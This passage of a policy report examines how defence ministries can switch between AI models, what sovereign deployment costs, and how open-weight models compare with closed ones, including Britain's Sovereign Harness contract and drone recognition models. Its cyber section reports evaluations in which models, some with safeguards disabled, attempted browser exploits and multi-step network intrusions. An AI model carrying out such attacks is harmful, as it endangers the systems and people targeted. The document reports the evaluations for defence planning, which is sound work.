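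Prompts don't carry over reliably between models either. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, could move a language model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and that a format that suited one model often did not suit another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but a staff that has spent a year refining prompts for one model will probably need to refine them again for another. Updates from the same supplier can also make existing prompts work less well. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023, partly because the newer version was less likely to reason step by step when asked.

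Accreditation only partly carries over to a new model. The approval of the network, servers and access controls can stand if the new model is a plain file of weights in the same format. Tests of how well the model does its job have to be repeated. If the model helps select targets, it may also need a new legal review, because the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare, and a model that picks different targets can amount to a new method.

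After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon needed about seven months to move most of its classified AI work, even with other American suppliers available. A smaller ministry in the middle of a war would not have that long to switch.

A military can switch models faster if it prepares in advance. If it runs a second model on a random 5 per cent of its real tasks, a staff with 2,000 tasks a day collects 3,000 comparisons a month for a modest amount of extra computing. It can then set the second model's thresholds, rewrite its prompts and complete its accreditation before it needs the model. Britain has begun to build the AI Model Arena, which could help with this and which the UK government describes as a vendor-neutral way of evaluating models for defence. The military has to repeat the preparation with every new version, so the budget has to cover it each year.

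### Britain's Sovereign Harness

On 2 December 2026 Britain gave Arondite, a British defence company with 80 employees, a £3.1 million contract for a project called Sovereign Harness. A harness is the software that gives a model data and tools and controls what it may do. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* says the project should let the defence ministry switch between models from many suppliers "without replacing the systems underneath". Arondite will extend Cobalt, its platform for planning and running missions, which the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* adds that ministers want to rely less on a small number of providers.

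The announcement does not name the models, the host or the holder of the keys, and it contains no test results because the work has only just begun. The government's earlier call for proposals, *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, asked firms to connect "frontier AI capabilities" across defence systems. Unless the ministry adds an open-weight or British model, the harness will mostly make it easier to switch between American models. A second contract from the same scheme, worth £2 million to the company Doubleword, will give the government access to open-weight models on British computers over 18 months, but the government has not said that the two projects will connect.

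The project belongs to Taskforce RAID, which the ministry set up to get AI to the front line quickly. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes what appears to be the same group as exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. Those exemptions will help it install new models fast, but the retesting that makes an exchange safe is slow, and people in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

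Thales' *The harness, not the model* also presents the harness as the decision that matters most for British defence. Thales, like Arondite, sells such systems and has a commercial interest in this advice, but NATO's dependence on Maven suggests the same conclusion. If the harness is harder to replace than the model, it matters a great deal who owns it, and here Britain departs from the decision-sovereignty design. Under the scheme's rules, Arondite keeps the intellectual property. The state gains a supplier under British law, which protects the state from an American order, but it does not own the orchestration layer. Arondite could raise its prices, go bankrupt or accept a foreign buyer, although ministers have legal powers to block a sale on national security grounds. A right to receive and modify the source code in such cases would cover most of this risk, but the government has not disclosed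 whether the contract includes one.

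## Which form of deployment suits which defence use?

Being able to swap models helps only if the replacement is good enough for the job and runs on computers the military can rely on. The six forms of deployment differ in both respects.

How far a form of deployment trails the best models depends mainly on whether the model's weights are open or closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A ministry that chose Ergo to avoid a Chinese model would be using a model nearly three months further behind.

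| Form | Who can read the data | Who can read the weights | Who can alter the model | Who can stop it | Distance behind the best models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | The supplier and its cloud partner | The supplier | The supplier, at any time | The supplier, its cloud partner, the producer state | None, unless someone withholds the newest model | Fees for use |
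| A foreign company's "sovereign cloud" | The operator, unless protected hardware prevents it | The supplier or cloud company | The supplier, through updates | The same parties, plus any local operator | Usually small | Fees for use, plus a premium |
| Licensed closed weights | The recipient | Whoever can release the key | The supplier, through updates | Whoever can withhold the key | Small at delivery, then growing until the next version | Licence fee and own computers |
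| Open weights run at home | The recipient | Anyone | The recipient | The recipient | About three to six months | Own computers |
| A model trained jointly by allies | Each ally reads its own | Every participant | The participants, as they agree | Nobody, for a copy an ally already holds | That of the base model, but it may lead at a narrow task | Shared |
| A national model | The recipient | The state or company | The state or company | The state or company | Large if trained from scratch | Millions for fine-tuning, billions for the frontier |

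### What control costs

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. At the slower rate, a state that matched a $300 million frontier run this year would need about $1.7 billion to match one two years later. It would also need a computing cluster to train the model on. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts.

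Matching an older model quickly gets cheaper because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A training run that cost $50 million in 2023 would cost a little over $2 million three years later, before counting savings from cheaper chips. A determined state can therefore build an older generation of model, and a South Korean project gives a rough idea of the price. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security's index of national projects, records that a group led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days. At an assumed rent of three dollars per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $8 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

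Few of these projects are entirely national. When CNAS launched the index in April 2026, about 70 per cent of projects had at least one foreign partner. By the August update the share was 63 per cent, and four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner involved an American company. The real fall may be smaller, because the index counts disclosed partners and a project without one may still run on American chips. Nvidia alone supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

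Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for the kinds of control that states without a frontier developer can buy:

- domestic computers that serve open-weight or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars;
- control over data, including the legal power to audit systems, costs little and mainly takes lawyers and institutions;
- a fine-tuned national model costs single-digit millions;
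- independent testing and the people to do it cost tens of millions a year.

A state that spent $100 million on computers, $25 million on five fine-tuned models and $30 million a year on testing would pay $275 million over five years. Training a single frontier model in late 2027 may cost between $1 billion and $3 billion, and its owner would soon need another.

A defence ministry can start with much less. At the prices above, an AI chip with its share of the cluster costs $30,000 to $50,000, so the sixty-four chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost two to three million dollars and draw about 100 kilowatts. A second installation in another city would double the cost and protect against losing one site to a missile or a fire. Sixty-four chips can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a whole government needs many more.

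### Unclassified office work

Ministry staff who draft letters, summarise public reports and translate need a model that is cheap, easy to access and good in their own language. They read what it writes before using it, which catches many of its errors. If the service stopped for eighteen days, as Fable 5 did in June, work would slow down but no operation would fail.

Access over the internet meets these needs, and a sovereign cloud meets them while protecting the text somewhat better. The data centre's location adds little by itself. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building data centres locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run them.

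The main remaining risk is that many individually harmless documents can together reveal a secret. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably subject to different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback. Few allied defence ministries would send their correspondence to a Chinese service, so their realistic second option is a European company such as Mistral, or an open-weight model on their own machines.

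### Intelligence analysis on a secret network

Suppose an analyst asks a model to compare a hundred intercepted messages with satellite reports. Neither the questions nor the logs may leave the building. The model has to run for months without a connection to its supplier, even in a crisis where the producer state and the recipient disagree. The analyst's service also needs to examine the weights, because its analysts cannot easily spot what a summary leaves out.

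These requirements exclude the internet and any cloud that a foreign company runs. For reading, translating and connecting reports, a model that is three to six months old is probably almost as useful as the newest one, so an open-weight model running on the service's own computers meets all the requirements. China's security establishment has reached the same conclusion. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, holding the weights lets Chinese government, financial and military users run models offline on classified data without relying on a foreign provider.

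A licensed closed-weight model is better than an open one, but the key holder may be able to stop it and the supplier may not permit a full inspection. A service that can afford both should run the open model as its base and the licensed one beside it. Staff can then check any report that only one model cites. An American or European open model is politically easier to choose, and it reduces the fear of a planted backdoor without removing it. Both models can still miss the same report, and both will go out of date if a dispute interrupts deliveries, though the service won't lose either one overnight.

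### A recognition model in a weapon that may be captured

Suppose an army flies small attack drones, each with a camera, a processor and a model that recognises armoured vehicles. An operator approves the target while the radio link holds, and the model keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few seconds, when jamming often cuts the link.

A drone's model has to run on board, not in the cloud or over the internet. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 30 metres while it waits one second for a distant server, and under jamming the answer may never come. The drone must also be able to start without a supplier's permission. How far the model trails the frontier hardly matters, because the best language model is no use on a processor this small. Recent images matter much more, since the enemy changes its camouflage within weeks.

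Over a campaign, the enemy is almost certain to capture a copy of the model. If it recovers a working processor from one flight in a hundred, the chance that it has at least one after 300 flights is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The army therefore has to design the model assuming that the enemy will have a copy. The enemy can then use the model, learn something about its training data, and test camouflage against it in private.

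A closed model under licence is a poor choice for drones that an enemy could capture. Protected hardware is weakest against an attacker who physically holds the processor, so the supplier would be exposing its weights to an enemy laboratory. If the supplier agreed at all, it would probably send an inferior version. A model trained jointly by allies can work well, but one ally's lost drone exposes what every ally contributed, so the partners must agree beforehand which images to train on and who may fly drones carrying the model.

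The best choice is a small vision model that the army fine-tunes itself from a public base model. If the army is worried about a backdoor in the base model, it can train its own from scratch. A model of, say, 100 million weights needs only a modest number of chips, so a national model is affordable in this case, unlike a national frontier model.

The army then decides what to include in the training data. It can use pictures of enemy tanks, because the enemy already knows what its own tanks look like, and pictures of friendly vehicles that are publicly known. It should leave out prototypes, unpublished aircraft and any image that reveals a secret sensor. The drone may then mistake a new friendly vehicle for a target, so the army can load the positions of its own units as no-strike areas before take-off and erase them after a few hours.

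Encrypting the model weights on a drone delays an enemy who captures it. The ground station can load a separate key into each drone's working memory at launch, so that a drone that crashes and loses power also loses its key, and the key from one captured drone does not decrypt the weights on the others. The enemy can still extract the weights from a drone that lands intact with its battery connected. A remote shut-off would add little, because jamming would block it and the enemy might learn to trigger it.

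The lasting problem is that an enemy can use a captured copy of the model to design camouflage. In an invented example, a model finds 80 per cent of vehicles, and a paint pattern designed this way cuts that to 30 per cent. If the whole fleet runs that model, the army's detection rate falls to 30 per cent. If the army instead flies four variants trained on different images, and the pattern works half as well against the three that the enemy has not captured, those three still find 55 per cent and the fleet as a whole finds about 49. Retraining every month on new pictures also helps, provided the enemy needs more than a month to design and paint a pattern.

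Each new version also needs testing, especially for mistakes about civilian vehicles. Retraining four variants every month produces 48 versions a year, so a team that needs two days to test each one would spend 96 working days a year on testing. An army that cannot spare that time should fly fewer variants or retrain less often. Even with testing, the enemy will know some of the model's blind spots, and the drone will sometimes pick the wrong vehicle after it loses its link.

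Larger models will soon run on equipment that is easy to lose as well. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes laptops due this autumn with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, able to run models of about 120 billion parameters. A command vehicle could carry one. The enemy gains nothing from capturing a public model, but losing the documents stored beside it, or any add-on trained on secret reports, would be serious. Staff should encrypt those separately and carry only what the mission needs.

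### Cyber defence, where the newest model matters most

In cyber defence both sides use the same tools, and an attacker with a newer model may find a flaw before the defender does. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how close Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 comes to the best closed models. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot presented the model.

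ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

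The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

The institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the American models, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The network had no active defenders and a deliberate way in. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a model that succeeded once might have a true success rate anywhere from almost zero to more than 40 per cent. If the true rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least once, so repeated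 attempts make up for much of the gap on a weak network. They do not help if the model cannot build the exploit at all.

The general gap in December, 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is by itself a poor guide to the gap in cyber work. In mid-July, Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world on a general index, according to the Atlantic Council, but fell far short on exploits. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the same month, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Those models had matched closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances.

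Open models have improved since then. The Next Web reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on a hacking test where its predecessor had scored 33, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training. Without that removal, it scored 90.5. The cyber gap in December is therefore probably between three and seven months, and testing K3.1 Pro on the institutes' own tasks would narrow that range. Moonshot's choice also shows defence ministries that a developer can deliberately weaken a skill they want from a fallback model.

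A defence ministry's cyber staff should use the newest closed model, over the internet or through a sovereign cloud, for code that is already widely known, such as commercial software and open-source libraries, because the supplier learns little from seeing it. The layout of secret networks and the list of unrepaired flaws should go only to a model on the ministry's own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, including sorting logs and deciding what to patch first, does not need a frontier model. They advise regularly practising the switch to the locally run model, so that an order like the one in June would weaken the defence but not end it. By UK AISI's estimates, practice is cheap, at $46 for a long run on GLM-5.2 compared with $85 on two of Anthropic's models.

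The ministry would still be exposed in the months between a cut-off and the arrival of an equally good open model. During that time, a hostile state with its own frontier models, or stolen access to someone else's, would have better tools. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the attacks seen so far mostly exploited unpatched machines and default passwords, and that a poor country gets more protection today from fixing those than from training a model.

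### Open weights as insurance

Grogan (2026) makes the boldest case for open weights in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, calling them the most governable form of AI for a state because no supplier can withdraw what the state already holds. Grogan also claims that open models match closed ones for most tasks, but the tests of Kimi K3 contradict that for cyber work. The withdrawal argument does not depend on parity, however, and the June order supports it. The day after the order, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with a promise of borderless access, and the Japanese company Sakana marketed its own model as free of export-control risk.

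Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* objects that uncritical use of Chinese open models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". This applies to a state that plans around the next Chinese release, but not to one that has stored the current model and the chips to run it. If a ministry lost access to all new models today, its stored model would be about three months behind the frontier, and fifteen months behind in a year. That would give it time to find another supplier or resolve the dispute.

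Storing a model's weights costs almost nothing. Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter fits on a few ordinary disks, and a ministry should download, fingerprint and store each good release as it appears. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against relying on a hosted copy, because somebody can close a distribution channel as easily as an API. The main expense is the chips, and a ministry that stores the weights but rents its computing from a foreign cloud has little protection if it loses access to that cloud.

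### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Both producer states have considered restricting open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that, after Kimi K3 appeared, American officials floated measures to keep Americans from using Chinese models, including the odd idea of export controls on imports. On 22 July a group of small technology companies pushed back, asking for rules based on a model's capabilities and users rather than on whether it is published. The group would accept stricter requirements for models that a company in a hostile state operates remotely, but not for public weights that an American company runs itself.

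Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement that Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and Mistral also signed, followed two days later. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Anthropic has since said it fears that authoritarian states will use powerful models for military superiority or repression, a concern that applies whether or not models are open. On that view, the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army, in which case banning public models from American offices would do little to reduce the danger.

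In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla makes open software and signed the July statement. A ban is still possible, because the House committees proposed in November to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. If that proposal became law, foreign companies with Pentagon contracts might have to remove such models too.

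China has sent conflicting signals about open AI models. On 8 July, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had discussed curbs on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, up to barring public release of their best models. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the chance to encourage open-source AI. The draft export rules followed in October. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a sign of a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models.

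The evidence is mixed. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports a state-media account's announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing within a week of the draft. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is still allowing open releases but making clear that it can stop them. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for making companies register exports while a list is still in draft, and suggests that officials want the data before deciding what to license. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, so the two-trillion-parameter threshold will cover more models over time.

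Chilukuri's reading is safer for planning, since a ministry that saves each release loses little if Beijing keeps allowing open releases. A dependable supply of American open models would help more. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that American open releases are voluntary one-offs, so nobody can plan around the next. It proposes that Congress let American developers cooperate on security without antitrust risk if they release capable open models on a regular schedule after independent tests.

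### Are national models worth the money?

Governments that train their own models want models that are not subject to foreign orders. South Korea's programme aims to reduce reliance on foreign closed models, and CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that about 40 per cent of national model projects now start from scratch, the highest share yet. CNAS says all of these lag far behind the frontier but some are good enough. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. Training a model also gives a state engineers who know how to do it, and the state will need them if it loses every foreign source of models.

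Woodward and Rogoyski make the strongest case against trying to build frontier models. They argue that for a state that starts with few resources, the attempt diverts billions of dollars and scarce specialists from things that would protect it more. Britain has far better resources than most states, yet its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. They cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI that is available.

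The harm that separate national models do to alliances is harder to measure. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars duplicating GPS, and countries that build their own AI models could repeat this with every generation. Allies with separate models also have to test each one, and their staffs may receive different answers from the same evidence. Frazier's fear that military projects will crowd out civilian ones applies here too. But if allies all rent one American model, a flaw in it or a decision by Washington to cut it off would affect them all at once. CNAS itself advises Washington that not even its closest allies will accept full dependence on the American stack.

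The right form of deployment depends on the size of the model. A national recognition model for drones or sonar costs little and suits secret data, and a language model fine-tuned for a few million dollars can also be worth having. A national frontier model is a bad purchase for a single middle power, which would spend more on it than on the whole portfolio above and still lag behind the leading models.

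### Can a producer state make its promise believable?

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate access as they do for energy or arms. A guarantee would include published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the producer state breaks its commitments. The US government could offer one through its programme for AI exports. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes this Commerce Department programme, open since April, in which groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell whole AI packages abroad. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), partners currently choose how to configure their systems, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud stay American or under American control.

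A promise of consultation would help against carelessness. The June order reached allied defenders partly because nobody in Washington had to ask about them first. Such a promise would help much less against a deliberate decision. A government will keep it as long as breaking it would do the government more harm than good, but in a grave crisis, when an ally's armed forces most need the model, the gain from breaking it can be very large. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the history of GPS that assurances are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse for AI because the models belong to companies with duties to shareholders and creditors. A government's guarantee also does not keep a bankrupt supplier running.

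Some recipients could retaliate. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are used to make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures those chips. Few allies have comparable leverage, and those that do would hurt themselves by using it.

The more reliable approach is to deliver a model before the crisis. The producer state could allow allies a permanent copy of each closed model, with the key, about six months after its release. By then an open-weight model will usually have matched it for general work, so the producer state would give away little that its rivals could not download. The ally would have a fallback about as old as Amazon's Ergo is now, from a supplier it already uses. The delay would have to be longer for models with unusual cyber skills. Suppliers would resist because they would lose control of the copies and still earn money from older models, and the price would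 have to reflect that. Even so, an ally could check that it had received the file, but it cannot check in advance that a promise of continued service will be kept.

The United States takes a similar precaution in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that directs national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control over mission systems.

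Allies can also pool their money. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 AI chips each. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars, so ten states sharing one would each pay $300 to $500 million, which a middle-sized defence budget could cover. The chips would still come from abroad, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. The American company SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 chips in one cluster, so a pooled European model would probably also lag behind the most advanced models.

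Pooling avoids the problem Britain faced when it lost its place in the Galileo satellite programme. Satellites stay under the operator's control, but every partner in a joint model can hold a complete copy of the weights from the first day. A partner that left would not get later versions but could keep running the current one, provided the agreement allowed it and the partner had the chips at home.
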